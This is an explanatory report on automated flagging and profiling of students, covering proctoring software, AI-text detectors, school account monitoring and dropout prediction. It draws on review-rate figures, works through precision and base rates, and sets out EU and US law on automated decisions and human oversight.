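# Human oversight of automated flagging and profiling in education

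## What do schools flag automatically, and where does a person come in?

Schools and universities hold a lot of data about their students, such as essays, exam recordings, test scores, absences and chat messages. Software checks much of it automatically and marks, or "flags", some students for attention. A flag can apply to a person (likely to drop out), a piece of work (probably machine-written) or a moment of behaviour (no face in front of the webcam). When the software uses personal data to evaluate a student or predict something about them, this is called profiling, although some laws have their own definitions of the term.

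Institutions usually promise that a person will examine a flag before it harms a student. The available figures suggest that many flags go unopened, so it matters what the software does on its own and when, if ever, a person looks.

### The main kinds of system

Proctoring software records webcam video, sound and computer logs while students sit an exam on a computer, often at home. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes live proctoring, where a person watches in real time, from recorded proctoring, where a person reviews the recording later, and automated proctoring, where software picks out suspicious events for a person to review. Respondus, which sells an automated system, lists flags that include a face missing from the frame, a second face, a dropped internet connection and an attempt to switch to another application.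 The software weights these events and gives each exam session a review priority of low, medium or high. A misconduct case may follow, but students can also be removed during the exam. The paper mentions a disabled student who was ejected from a test for using a zoom function.

AI-text detectors estimate what percentage of an essay a language model wrote. The best known is from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already had. A high percentage can lead to an awkward conversation, a misconduct hearing or a penalty.

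Monitoring software for school accounts scans what students type, send and search for. It began to spread in American classrooms after a law in 2000 required schools with certain federal funds to block inappropriate websites, according to IndyStar's *Schools can monitor students to the keystroke. Is it worth it?* Monitoring goes further than blocking because it links worrying words to a named student and alerts staff. Gaggle's product is typical. It uses keywords and machine learning to search email, documents, chat and calendar entries for signs of self-harm, bullying, abuse or planned violence, according to the company's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*. Lightspeed Systems, a competitor, now also draws safety alerts from students' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The consequences for students range from a talk with a counsellor to a night in a cell. *Schools are using AI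 to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that a 13-year-old in Tennessee was arrested over an offensive joke in a school chat, and that nearly 500 alerts over four years in a Florida district led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluation.

Early warning systems predict which students will fail or drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines Wisconsin's system in detail. The system uses more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8, including race, gender, family income, test scores and school size. It estimates the student's chance of finishing high school on time, then uses cut-offs to assign a risk category. School counsellors use the categories mainly to decide whom to help first when a new cohort enters ninth grade. In this system a flag is meant to benefit the student,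 so errors usually harm students who were not flagged.

Attention and emotion sensing systems are meant to infer a student's state of mind during a lesson. Some use a camera, while others use only the student's clicks and answers in a tutoring program. They label the student as, for example, bored or confused, and a teacher may then step in or the program may change the exercise. Signs of boredom may vary from place to place, and Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, cite research on whether one such detector was equally accurate for pupils in urban and rural schools.

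Automated marking need not flag anyone, but it raises the same question of when a person checks the output. The output is a grade, so it affects the student as soon as it is produced. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a university course in which an AI system fetched each student's program after the deadline, examined the student on it in a booked slot and produced a grade.

Profiling is also used to look for fraud in student grants. For years DUO, the Dutch agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to pick out students for checks from among those who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents. The profile used the student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' address. Inspectors could visit students with high scores at home, and students found to have committed fraud could have to repay money and pay a fine.

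### One flag from start to finish

Suppose a student writes an essay without any help and the university runs it through Turnitin's detector. The software needs at least 300 words of continuous prose, and Turnitin says it does not work reliably on poetry, code or bullet points. Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* explains that the software cuts the essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words to keep each sentence in context. The model then scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for whether a person or an AI wrote it. The instructor gets one figure based on these scores, the percentage of the text that the model classes as likely AI-written.

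The software then applies a threshold to the score. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* explains that results from 1 to 19 per cent appear only as an asterisk, with no number or highlighted passages, because the company's tests found more false positives in that range. At 20 per cent the report shows both, which in practice flags the essay. Turnitin chose this threshold, and it applies to every essay before a teacher reads it. Other products give the customer some control. An instructor who uses Respondus can choose strict, standard or relaxed sensitivity, and the strict setting adds a separate flag for a partly hidden face.

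Sometimes the data have a gap where a threshold for flagging students could go. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) looked at the logs of 52 students in a 25-question exam and marked a question as suspicious if the student copied from it, right-clicked or left the exam window while it was on screen. Twenty-five students had no suspicious questions and four had one or two, while most of the others had them in more than half of the exam. A threshold in that gap would neatly separate the students who often did these things from those who rarely or never did, but it wouldn't establish who had cheated.

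The instructor normally reviews the essay. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a high score is not proof of misconduct, and asks them to consider whether the assignment or the student's style is formulaic, which makes a false positive more likely. How much a reviewer can find out depends on what the flag points to. If Respondus wrongly marks a student as missing, the instructor can see the student in the video. A plagiarism match leads to a document that the instructor and the student can both read. An AI score points to nothing anyone can check, as Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) objects, so the reviewer has to look for other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation about the essay.

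The instructor then drops the matter or reports it. At Washington State University, a report goes to a hearing board, and the detector's output cannot be the only evidence. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the board's cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted only a detector result, according to *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo from the provost's office there (Davis, 2026). Those students still had to face an accusation, and waiting for a decision can also harm students. Government Technology reports that one graduate student's case stayed under review for several weeks, and that another student was told she could not graduate until hers was settled.

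Students may also learn of the flag late. Davis complains that the detector's report goes to the instructor, not the student, who therefore cannot raise a problem first. Under Turnitin's guide, instructors may share the report, so whether students see it depends partly on local practice.

The process ends with a record and perhaps an appeal. Systems differ in what they keep on file. Gaggle deletes material after 30 days if it found no threat, but keeps incidents until the student leaves the district, the contract ends or the district asks for deletion. An appeal usually begins inside the institution and can go on to an outside body, which in England and Wales is the student ombudsman. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes an autistic student who was penalised over a detector flag and won only on reconsideration. The same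 software had wrongly flagged an earlier piece of the student's work.

### Where a person may act

The safest time for a person to review a flag is before it has any consequences. Rutgers' *Remote Proctoring Recommendations for Faculty* asks instructors to review every flag before they report a student, because any sound or movement in the room can raise one. Gaggle describes a longer process, in which one employee reviews the item and its context and discards false positives, and a second judges how urgent the rest are. Gaggle then emails the school or, in an emergency, calls. If three attempts to reach the school fail and a child's life seems in danger, Gaggle contacts the police.

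It is harder to say whether other companies do anything similar. Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* claims that no competitor has a person review every alert. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) compared the websites of 14 monitoring companies in 2024 and found that all 14 generated alerts automatically and six reported a human review team. It lists Gaggle among the companies without one, which is probably a mistake given how much detail Gaggle provides about its reviewers. All of this evidence comes from what companies advertise, so it doesn't establish what their staff do.

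A person may instead review only some of the flags, in which case it matters how they choose them. Respondus sorts sessions by priority so that an instructor can start with the most concerning ones. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it reveals little about the sessions at the bottom of the list. Reviewing a random sample would show roughly how often the software is wrong across all its flags, but it would not help wrongly flagged students outside the sample.

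Human review may also happen only after a student complains. *Explain Your Code* describes a course in which students could appeal any grade to a human, but notes that appeals add human judgement only for the students who choose to make them. A student who doesn't know that a flag exists, or who is afraid to make a fuss, gets no human review.

Sometimes no one reviews a flag before it has consequences, or at all. Lurye reports that in Lawrence, Kansas, software deleted photography students' pictures from their school accounts as suspected nudity, and the principal's office called the students in afterwards. Backup copies showed that the flag was a false alarm.

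The effect of an unread flag on a student therefore depends on what happens by default. If nothing happens until a person acts, an unread proctoring flag doesn't harm the student, though it is also useless to the university. An unread dropout warning, however, means the student doesn't get the help it was meant to prompt. If the software deletes, blocks or grades by itself, its errors stand unless a person catches them.

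### Reviewing a flag and overseeing a system

Human review means that a person examines one flag and its evidence. Human oversight is the wider set of arrangements that let people monitor a system's performance, override its outputs, change its settings or switch it off. An institution can have either one without the other, although people often use the terms interchangeably.

Washington State University exercised oversight when it canceled its detector contract in February 2026. The provost's office considered the likely number of false positives and the hearing boards' record, then withdrew the product for everyone without needing to reopen any essays. The Lawrence district also exercised oversight when it adjusted its monitoring software to reduce false alerts.

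Some faults are visible only at this level, and a counsellor reading one pupil's score, however carefully, cannot notice them. Perdomo and colleagues used nearly a decade of Wisconsin data and found that the early warning system did sort pupils by risk. About 97 per cent of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, against 70 per cent of those it rated high-risk. But they could not establish that it raised graduation rates. Their best estimate was a gain of 5 per cent for pupils in the high-priority group, with a plausible range from a loss of 2 to a gain of 12. They also found that the system could put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

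Conversely, a university may audit its proctoring software every year and publish the results, but a student who is falsely flagged still needs someone to watch the video. So even when a system is described as "under human oversight", a person may not look at a given student's case.

### What it means for a flag to be wrong

A false positive is a flag on a student who does not have the property the system is looking for, such as an honest student flagged for cheating. A false negative is a failure to flag a student who does have it. Three measures describe how often flagging goes wrong, and they are easy to confuse because each is a share of a different group.

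The false positive rate is the share of innocent students who are flagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all students who actually cheated or are actually about to drop out.

Even if detection software has a low false positive rate, most of the students it flags can be innocent when few students cheat, because a small share of the many innocent students can outnumber the cheats it catches. The same software will mostly be right when cheating is common. Mount Royal University cites a worked example by Bassett and colleagues (2026) in which the chance that a flagged essay was AI-written ranged from under half to over 95 per cent, depending only on the share of students who used AI. Universities rarely know that share, so an instructor cannot tell how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written.

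Schools can sometimes estimate precision directly, if someone checks the flags and records the results. Over ten months, Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents to school officials in Lawrence, who judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. By their judgment, precision was a little over a third. That figure doesn't measure how many students in real trouble the software missed.

### Three questions

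Is it acceptable to profile students in these ways when a person examines only a small share of the flags? The answer may depend on whether the system offers tutoring or can end a degree.

Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which three-quarters of British students who use AI felt stressed that software would wrongly flag their work as cheating. Studiosity, a company that sells student support, paid for the poll, but the fear is believable, and it affects many students whose work will never be flagged.

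How can institutions find and correct errors and bias in these systems if errors are hardest to see in the cases nobody checks?

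## How often does anyone check a flag?

The best evidence on review rates comes from online exams and rests largely on two figures, both several years old. They suggest that people look at between a tenth and a seventh of what proctoring software flags. Elsewhere people check nearly every flag, and the rate depends heavily on who is responsible for checking.

### Two figures from online exams

ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling fully automated exam monitoring, saying in part that schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11 per cent of the sessions its software had flagged. The company stood to gain from this finding because it also sold live proctoring and planned to move its automated customers to services with human proctors. The announcement doesn't give the number of sessions, the period or the definition of a review, so outsiders can't check the figure. But ProctorU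 was also admitting that one of its own products did not work as intended, which makes the figure somewhat easier to believe. Higher Ed Dive reports that under the new arrangement, a trained proctor and a second person must both verify suspicious behaviour before the instructor receives a report.

The other figure comes from auditors who worked for the board that governs Iowa's public universities and had no proctoring service to sell. They examined the University of Iowa's online courses from autumn 2019, in which many instructors used a proctoring program called Proctorio. The university's distance education office had offered to check the alerts for instructors, and 73 per cent of instructors declined, according to Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*. ProctorU cites the auditors' result as 14 per cent of flagged sessions reviewed, but that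 figure covers only the courses of instructors who declined. Where instructors had accepted the offer, staff reviewed more than 90 per cent of alerts. If both groups of courses produced alerts at a similar rate, the share reviewed across the university was about a third.

The auditors worried that cheating would go undetected and wanted the university to hold instructors accountable for failing to review alerts properly. The official summary, the Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020), describes this more mildly as a recommendation for procedures to review Proctorio alerts consistently. The university responded by making central review the default.

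Later accounts have confused what both figures measure. EFF, an American digital rights group, reports them as the share of faculty who review flags, which is a different quantity. A review rate of 11 per cent could mean that one instructor in nine checks every flag, or that every instructor checks one flag in nine. In the first case, whether anyone checks a student's flag depends on who teaches the course.

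No newer review rate for proctoring flags seems to be public, though companies and universities may well have one. EFF called on each proctoring company to publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss. Information about school monitoring is just as scarce. Lurye notes that companies don't disclose their false alarm rates, so the public learns them only where a school tracks its own alerts. According to FOX 26's *Houston-area districts confirm A.I. monitoring tools on student devices*, it is still unclear how many alerts districts there receive and what share are false.

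### Where people do check

In October 2020 California held its bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, online for the first time. ExamSoft's software flagged the videos of 3,190 of the 8,920 people who took it remotely. After staff reviewed the videos, the State Bar sent 432 notices of a possible violation. By 8 January 2021 it had upheld 47 of them and six were pending, according to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*. EFF describes this as 98 per cent of flagged examinees being cleared. Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021) reports that the upheld violations included leaving the camera's view and having food or drink in the exam area, so not all 47 people had necessarily cheated.

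The State Bar said that staff reviewed the flagged videos first and that managers then reviewed those that had led to notices. But Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the candidates, said the notices went out before any human had reviewed the files. The timing of the review mattered because candidates who received a notice had ten days to reply and faced a possible score of zero or a mark against their character record, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. They also could not sit the next exam while a decision was pending. One candidate received a notice for using an electronic device after his laptop crashed during the first essay and he phoned for technical help.

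Other states took much less action over their online exams that month. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, and Texas, with 1,116, sent fewer than 20 notices. The head of another exam software company suggested that some states may have ignored harmless behaviour, such as a glance away from the screen, that others treated as a violation. If so, the number of accusations depended on local policy as well as on what candidates did.

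A New Zealand university had even more flags to deal with in 2020. It had asked ExamSoft to set broad criteria, and the software flagged 6,670 of 8,188 exams (Gourley, 2020, *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem*). The university read the written comments attached to the flags, and invigilators then watched 351 videos, investigated 13 cases and confirmed ten. The review rate depends on what counts as a review. It may have been close to 100 per cent if reading a comment is enough, but it was about 5 per cent if a reviewer has to watch the video.

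School monitoring can involve two rounds of human review. McIntosh-Goldman (2025), in *Unlocking Student Safety*, a marketing article on Gaggle's website, states that the company's reviewers send schools alerts for less than 3 per cent of what its software flags. Lurye reports that officials in Lawrence still dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts they received, including more than 200 set off by homework. If Lawrence is typical, only about one in a hundred of the software's flags leads a school to a problem it considers real. This estimate is rough because it combines a company-wide figure with one district's judgements from a different period, and it leaves out any real problems that Gaggle's reviewers discarded.

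In its first weeks using Gaggle, the Lawrence district recorded 408 "detections" and 188 alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*. Alerts equalled 46 per cent of detections, far above the company's 3 per cent. The two figures probably count different things, and the district may have received its detections only after Gaggle's reviewers had discarded most of the flags. Review rates are often hard to compare because a company can count every match its software makes, while a school can count only what reaches it.

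Polk County, the Florida district whose Gaggle alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, has figures on what followed its alerts but not on how many were accurate. About one alert in seven led authorities to have a child examined against their will under a state law, the Baker Act. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but a hospitalisation shows only that an adult took the alert seriously, not that the alert was right. An examination prompted by a wrong alert can also do harm. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

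### How many false flags nobody sees

An example shows how a low review rate combines with software errors. Suppose students sit 10,000 exams and cheat in 2 per cent of them. The software flags 80 per cent of the exams with cheating and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. People then review a random 11 per cent of the flags.

| | Exams | Flagged | Reviewed | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
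| Cheating | 200 | 160 | 18 | 142 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 490 | 54 | 436 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 72 | 578 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are correct, so precision is about 25 per cent. Reviewers see 72 flags. Even if they judge all of them correctly, 436 honest exams still carry an unreviewed flag, and 142 flagged cases of cheating go unnoticed.

The general formula for precision is:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

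Here b is the base rate, s is the share of cheating that the software flags, and f is the false positive rate. With the numbers above, precision is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 0.25. If students cheated in 20 per cent of exams and nothing else changed, precision would rise to 80 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 1 per cent at the original base rate would raise precision to only about 62 per cent.

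The denominator in the formula is the share of all exams that the software flags. Even if the software flags every cheat, precision can't be higher than the base rate divided by that share. For example, ExamSoft flagged nearly 36 per cent of California's remote candidates. If 2 per cent of them had cheated, at most one flag in 18 could have been correct. For most of the flags to be correct, at least 18 per cent of the candidates would have had to cheat.

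A programming course at Purdue University is close to the opposite case. In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) describe a program that searches the saved versions of each student's code for signs that a language model wrote it, such as features the course hasn't taught or a burst of 30 or more new lines added faster than a student is likely to type. Argus ranks students by total score, and staff start at the top. In spring 2026, staff found enough evidence to pursue all but four of the 150 highest-ranked students. They concluded that 267 of the 584 students who took the first midterm had used a language model. With a base rate near one half, the small number of false flags at the top of the list isn't surprising. However, the reviewers could see the scores, so their agreement with the software is not an independent test of it.

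Ranking flags by score also changes which ones go unread. If the 72 reviews in the worked example went to the flags with the highest scores, and higher scores meant cheating was more likely, reviewers would find more than 18 cases of cheating. They would also see fewer false flags, leaving more than 436 unexamined. Reviewers would then be less likely to notice that an honest student with a middling score had been wrongly flagged.

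### Why review lapses

The most obvious reason is lack of time. ProctorU estimated that reviewing the recordings of a one-hour exam for a class of 150 can take nine hours, or 3.6 minutes per student. At that pace, reviewing the 650 flags in the worked example would take 39 hours. A university could find that time, but an instructor who also has 150 exams to mark may not be able to.

Reviewing code takes even longer. The Purdue course produced 381,748 saved versions across 7,769 submissions in one semester, and Racovan and colleagues call full human review infeasible. Without the tool, reading one student's work took more than ten minutes, so one reviewer would need nearly 100 hours to get through 584 students. With the tool, the median was about a minute and a half. Three staff members each spent about eight hours reviewing the 300 highest-scoring students, plus any student who ranked in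 the top 150 on a single assignment. So software can make review practical as well as create the need for it, provided that staff get those hours.

The workload also depends on the threshold for flagging. The New Zealand university chose broad criteria, which flagged four in five exams. Lawrence's older web filter, which matched keywords without regard to context, produced 546,572 detections in a few weeks, while Gaggle produced 408 over the same period. No school staff could read half a million detections, so in practice they review very little of what such a filter logs.

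Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the Iowa instructors turned down free help and then left most of the alerts unread. Miller doesn't report their reasons. Some may have meant to check the alerts themselves, and others may never have thought it was their job. The companies say it isn't theirs. EFF quotes Proctorio as saying it leaves all decisions about exam integrity to the institution or exam administrator, and objects that companies advertise their software's ability to detect cheating but blame schools when it goes wrong. If the institution then leaves the matter to each instructor and nobody asks for a record, an unread alert has consequences only for the student.

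In Lawrence, staff were willing to check alerts, but the process was still confused. The district held a day of training before it introduced Gaggle but didn't include the mental health staff on its contact lists, and some of them started receiving alerts without knowing what they were or what to do about them. Administrators had expected alerts only rarely but got them at all hours, and the superintendent apologised to staff for the intrusion on their free time. Only nine of the 188 alerts were in the urgent category. A school board member pointed out that state law requires parental consent before a mental health evaluation, so a counsellor who read an alert about suicidal thoughts could do little until they had reached a parent.

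In its reply to a public records request, which Budington published in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, the district says administrators did review the less urgent alerts and responded to the urgent ones immediately. The district has since replaced Gaggle with another product, and a district-level team now manages the alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. Like Iowa's default, this gives the work to people who know they are responsible for it.

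Instructors may also stop checking because little comes of it. Casagrand, Myers and Szentkirályi (2021) spoke to faculty and honour code board members at the University of Colorado Boulder for *Proctorio Review at CU-Boulder Report*. Both groups agreed that Proctorio's data alone could not establish that a student had cheated. Instructors at the University of Texas at Austin used proctoring software extensively in 2020–21 but referred only 27 cases for misconduct, of which the university upheld 13, according to a report quoted in a news story on the AI Incident Database. The small number of referrals could mean that few students cheated, that the software deterred cheating, or that hardly anyone opened the flags.

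Finally, some instructors value proctoring software as a deterrent, which doesn't require them to read its flags. Balash, Korkes and colleagues (2023), in *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed instructors at George Washington University. Of the 125 who completed the survey, only 26 had used proctoring software, so the percentages mean little, but the comments are informative. Several users thought that the software deterred cheating better than it caught it. One saw a benefit even when the monitoring was switched off, because students still went through the system and believed that someone was always watching them. Casagrand and colleagues also heard that Proctorio did more to deter cheating than to detect it, although they warn that enthusiastic users were over-represented among the faculty they met.

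This kind of deterrence requires students to believe that someone might look, and it can work for a while even if nobody does. But the software keeps producing flags, so an instructor who never meant to read them still has a list of students under suspicion.

### What becomes of an unread flag

People often ignore flags, which is probably what happened to most of the unread alerts in Iowa. According to guidance from two testing industry associations, which ProctorU quotes, recording an exam can improve security over no proctoring, but only if someone reviews all of the videos afterwards.

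A flag that nobody checks can also affect an instructor's opinion of a student. Proctorio gives test takers a suspicion rating, and an instructor can see a high rating without opening the video behind it. They might then mark an ambiguous answer more harshly or hesitate to write the student a reference. An audit that counts opened alerts would miss this, and the student would have no decision to contest. How often this happens is unknown.

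Sometimes people or software act on a flag that nobody has read. EFF believes that instructors have punished students on automated results alone "perhaps the majority of the time". The review rates don't support so strong a claim, because they show that most flags went unread but not how many of those led to a penalty. There is firmer evidence of software acting by itself, as when it deleted the photography students' pictures in Lawrence. The New Zealand university also held back the grades of 87 students while it reviewed its flags, and it confirmed misconduct in only ten cases.

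A flag may also stay on file. In Lawrence, Gaggle sent no alert for minor offences such as swearing, its lowest category, but kept data on them in case someone wanted to review them later. One instructor surveyed by Balash and colleagues saw a benefit in proctoring software leaving a permanent record of a student's behaviour during an exam. Such a record might clear a student as well as incriminate one. But a false flag that did no harm when it was new can look like part of a pattern if someone accuses the same student a year later, when the student may not remember why they looked away from the screen.

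## What does the law require when students are profiled?

Laws on automated decisions mostly regulate what happens as a result of a flag, so a flag that nobody reads is usually lawful as long as nobody acts on it. The European Union has the most detailed rules, Britain recently relaxed its version, and the United States relies on older laws about fair procedure, school records and discrimination.

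### When a score becomes a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all the data these systems use. In *Nowak* (2017) the EU's Court of Justice held that even a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling but isn't limited to it, so the article can apply to essay scoring whether or not scoring counts as profiling the writer.

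There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Universities would struggle to rely on the contract exception, since they have long investigated cheating without fully automated decisions. Consent is also doubtful when a student must accept the software or miss the exam. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the student can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

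In joint guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities explained that human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. A lecturer who only looks again at an AI-text detector's score doesn't meet this standard, because they have considered no other data.

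In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice considered a related question, whether a score can itself be the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in which the agency had no duties under Article 22 and the lender couldn't explain the score.

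Suppose a lecturer at a European university sees an AI score of 85 per cent and gives the essay zero without reading it. The lecturer entered the mark but only passed on the software's result, so the decision is solely automated under the 2018 guidelines. *SCHUFA* supports this conclusion because the lecturer drew strongly on the score. One zero in a minor assignment may not be significant enough for Article 22, but failing a course or losing a place at university probably is. In that case the university has broken the law unless an exception applies. The university would normally be responsible rather than the software company, because such companies usually process essays on a university's behalf, whereas SCHUFA produced scores on its own account.

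If the lecturer instead forwards the flag unread to a misconduct board, and the board reads the student's drafts and questions the student, the board's finding is a human decision unless it simply defers to the score. It is less clear whether the accusation alone significantly affects the student. An inquiry that ends within a week probably doesn't, but one that delays graduation might.

If the lecturer never opens the flag and nothing happens, Article 22 doesn't apply, because there is no decision. A review rate of 11 per cent is therefore not a breach in itself. The GDPR's general duties still apply to the unread flags. The university must have a lawful reason to process the data, keep them accurate, tell students about the processing and delete what it no longer needs. It must also assess the risks in advance if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to students' rights.

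### What a student can find out

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, which of their data it used to reach the result and how. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the outcome may. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

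If a student lost marks over an AI-detection score that no one reviewed, the university would have to explain what in the essay raised the score, and perhaps what would have lowered it. A percentage alone would not be enough. The university might struggle to explain the score, because detector companies don't publish their models.

This right to an explanation of how the software reached its result applies only to automated decisions, so a student may lose it once a person has properly reviewed the flag. The student could still ask the university for a copy of their personal data, which should include the score, and ask it to correct any inaccurate data.

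The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing Article 22 of the GDPR. As amended, the AI Act still leaves data protection law as it was, apart from two specific provisions. In a separate proposal from November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed restating Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let organisations rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would remove the strongest argument against universities that use the exception, though students could still ask for human intervention.

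### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to a system based on its intended purpose, whether or not the system has made a decision about anyone. The Act's strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. Most of the duties fall on providers, who develop systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, such as schools, who use them.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and Limante (2026) quotes the four in education:

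- deciding on access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests

A provider can exempt a listed system under Article 6(3) if the system does only minor work, such as sorting applications by the year of study applied for. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. This rule only removes the exemption, so profiling students for a purpose outside the list doesn't make a system high-risk.

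Much therefore depends on how regulators read the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give its interpretation, with examples, but they are not binding. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

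The European Commission treats proctoring software as high-risk whether students sit the exam online or in a hall, and whether the software analyses their behaviour live or afterwards. Its examples include software that combines facial recognition with keystroke analysis and screen monitoring.

One of the draft's exceptions is hard to defend. It covers a case in which a proctor notices a student looking away from the screen and uses an AI system to confirm the suspicion. The system compares the student's behaviour with known patterns of cheating and reports whether it matches. The Commission would exempt this system because it improves on human work that is already complete. But the system evaluates the student's behaviour, so it appears to meet the draft's definition of profiling. If it does, Article 6(3) rules out the exemption. A proctor who is looking for confirmation may also be especially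 likely to trust the system's result.

The draft doesn't mention AI-text detectors, but its reasoning suggests that most of their use falls outside the list. It excludes software that checks homework, essays and other assignments for plagiarism or improper collaboration, because students usually do this work unsupervised and the software examines it only after submission. The same reasoning would apply to a detector that checks coursework, and to Purdue's code-checking program, Argus, if a European university used it on homework. A detector that checks essays from a supervised exam could be high-risk, since the draft counts plagiarism during a test as prohibited behaviour. The same detector could therefore be subject to very different duties depending on where the student wrote the essay, even though a false accusation might do as much harm in either case.

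Early warning systems are harder to classify, and the draft doesn't name them either. It excludes from the high-risk category learning analytics platforms that track students' engagement and progress to inform teachers, on the grounds that they support learning and generally don't make final decisions about a student's path. A dropout model that only tells counsellors whom to help first would probably fall under this exclusion, so a system like Wisconsin's could profile pupils by race and family income and still fall outside the high-risk rules. It would be high-risk if the school also used it to decide who may take an advanced course.

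The Commission's updated guidelines for educators may give schools a different impression. They list student progress tracking among the uses that may be high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. The two documents can be reconciled, because "may" leaves room for exceptions, but a school that read only one could easily misclassify its system.

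Software that proposes marks is high-risk in Europe if the marks count towards a final grade, so the automated oral examination in *Explain Your Code* would qualify. Software that assesses eligibility for scholarships is also high-risk. The European Commission suggests that monitoring pupils in corridors and canteens for signs of bullying is not high-risk unless the system also identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. By the same logic, software that scans school accounts for signs of self-harm would probably fall outside the high-risk education uses.

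A provider can't avoid the high-risk rules merely by requiring a person to review the output. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, though it can help show that the system's task is minor. Human review is also one of the duties that may come with a high-risk system.

### The ban on reading emotions

The AI Act bans some systems regardless of human review. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in education among the practices that have been illegal since February 2025. Emotion recognition is still allowed for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

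The Commission's separate guidelines on banned practices limit the rule to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. A webcam system that labels pupils as bored would therefore be illegal, while a tutoring program that infers boredom from wrong answers probably would not. The guidelines also allow eye tracking that checks where a student is looking during an exam, because it doesn't infer an emotion, but a proctoring product that went on to label the student "nervous" would be illegal.

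### Does Article 14 require someone to check every flag?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the main provision on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much of this is necessary depends on the risks and the context.

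Nothing in this list requires a person to examine every flag, and Article 14(5) makes it hard to argue that such a duty is implied. It forbids deployers of remote biometric identification systems to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators evidently knew how to require a check on each result, and they did so only for this kind of system.

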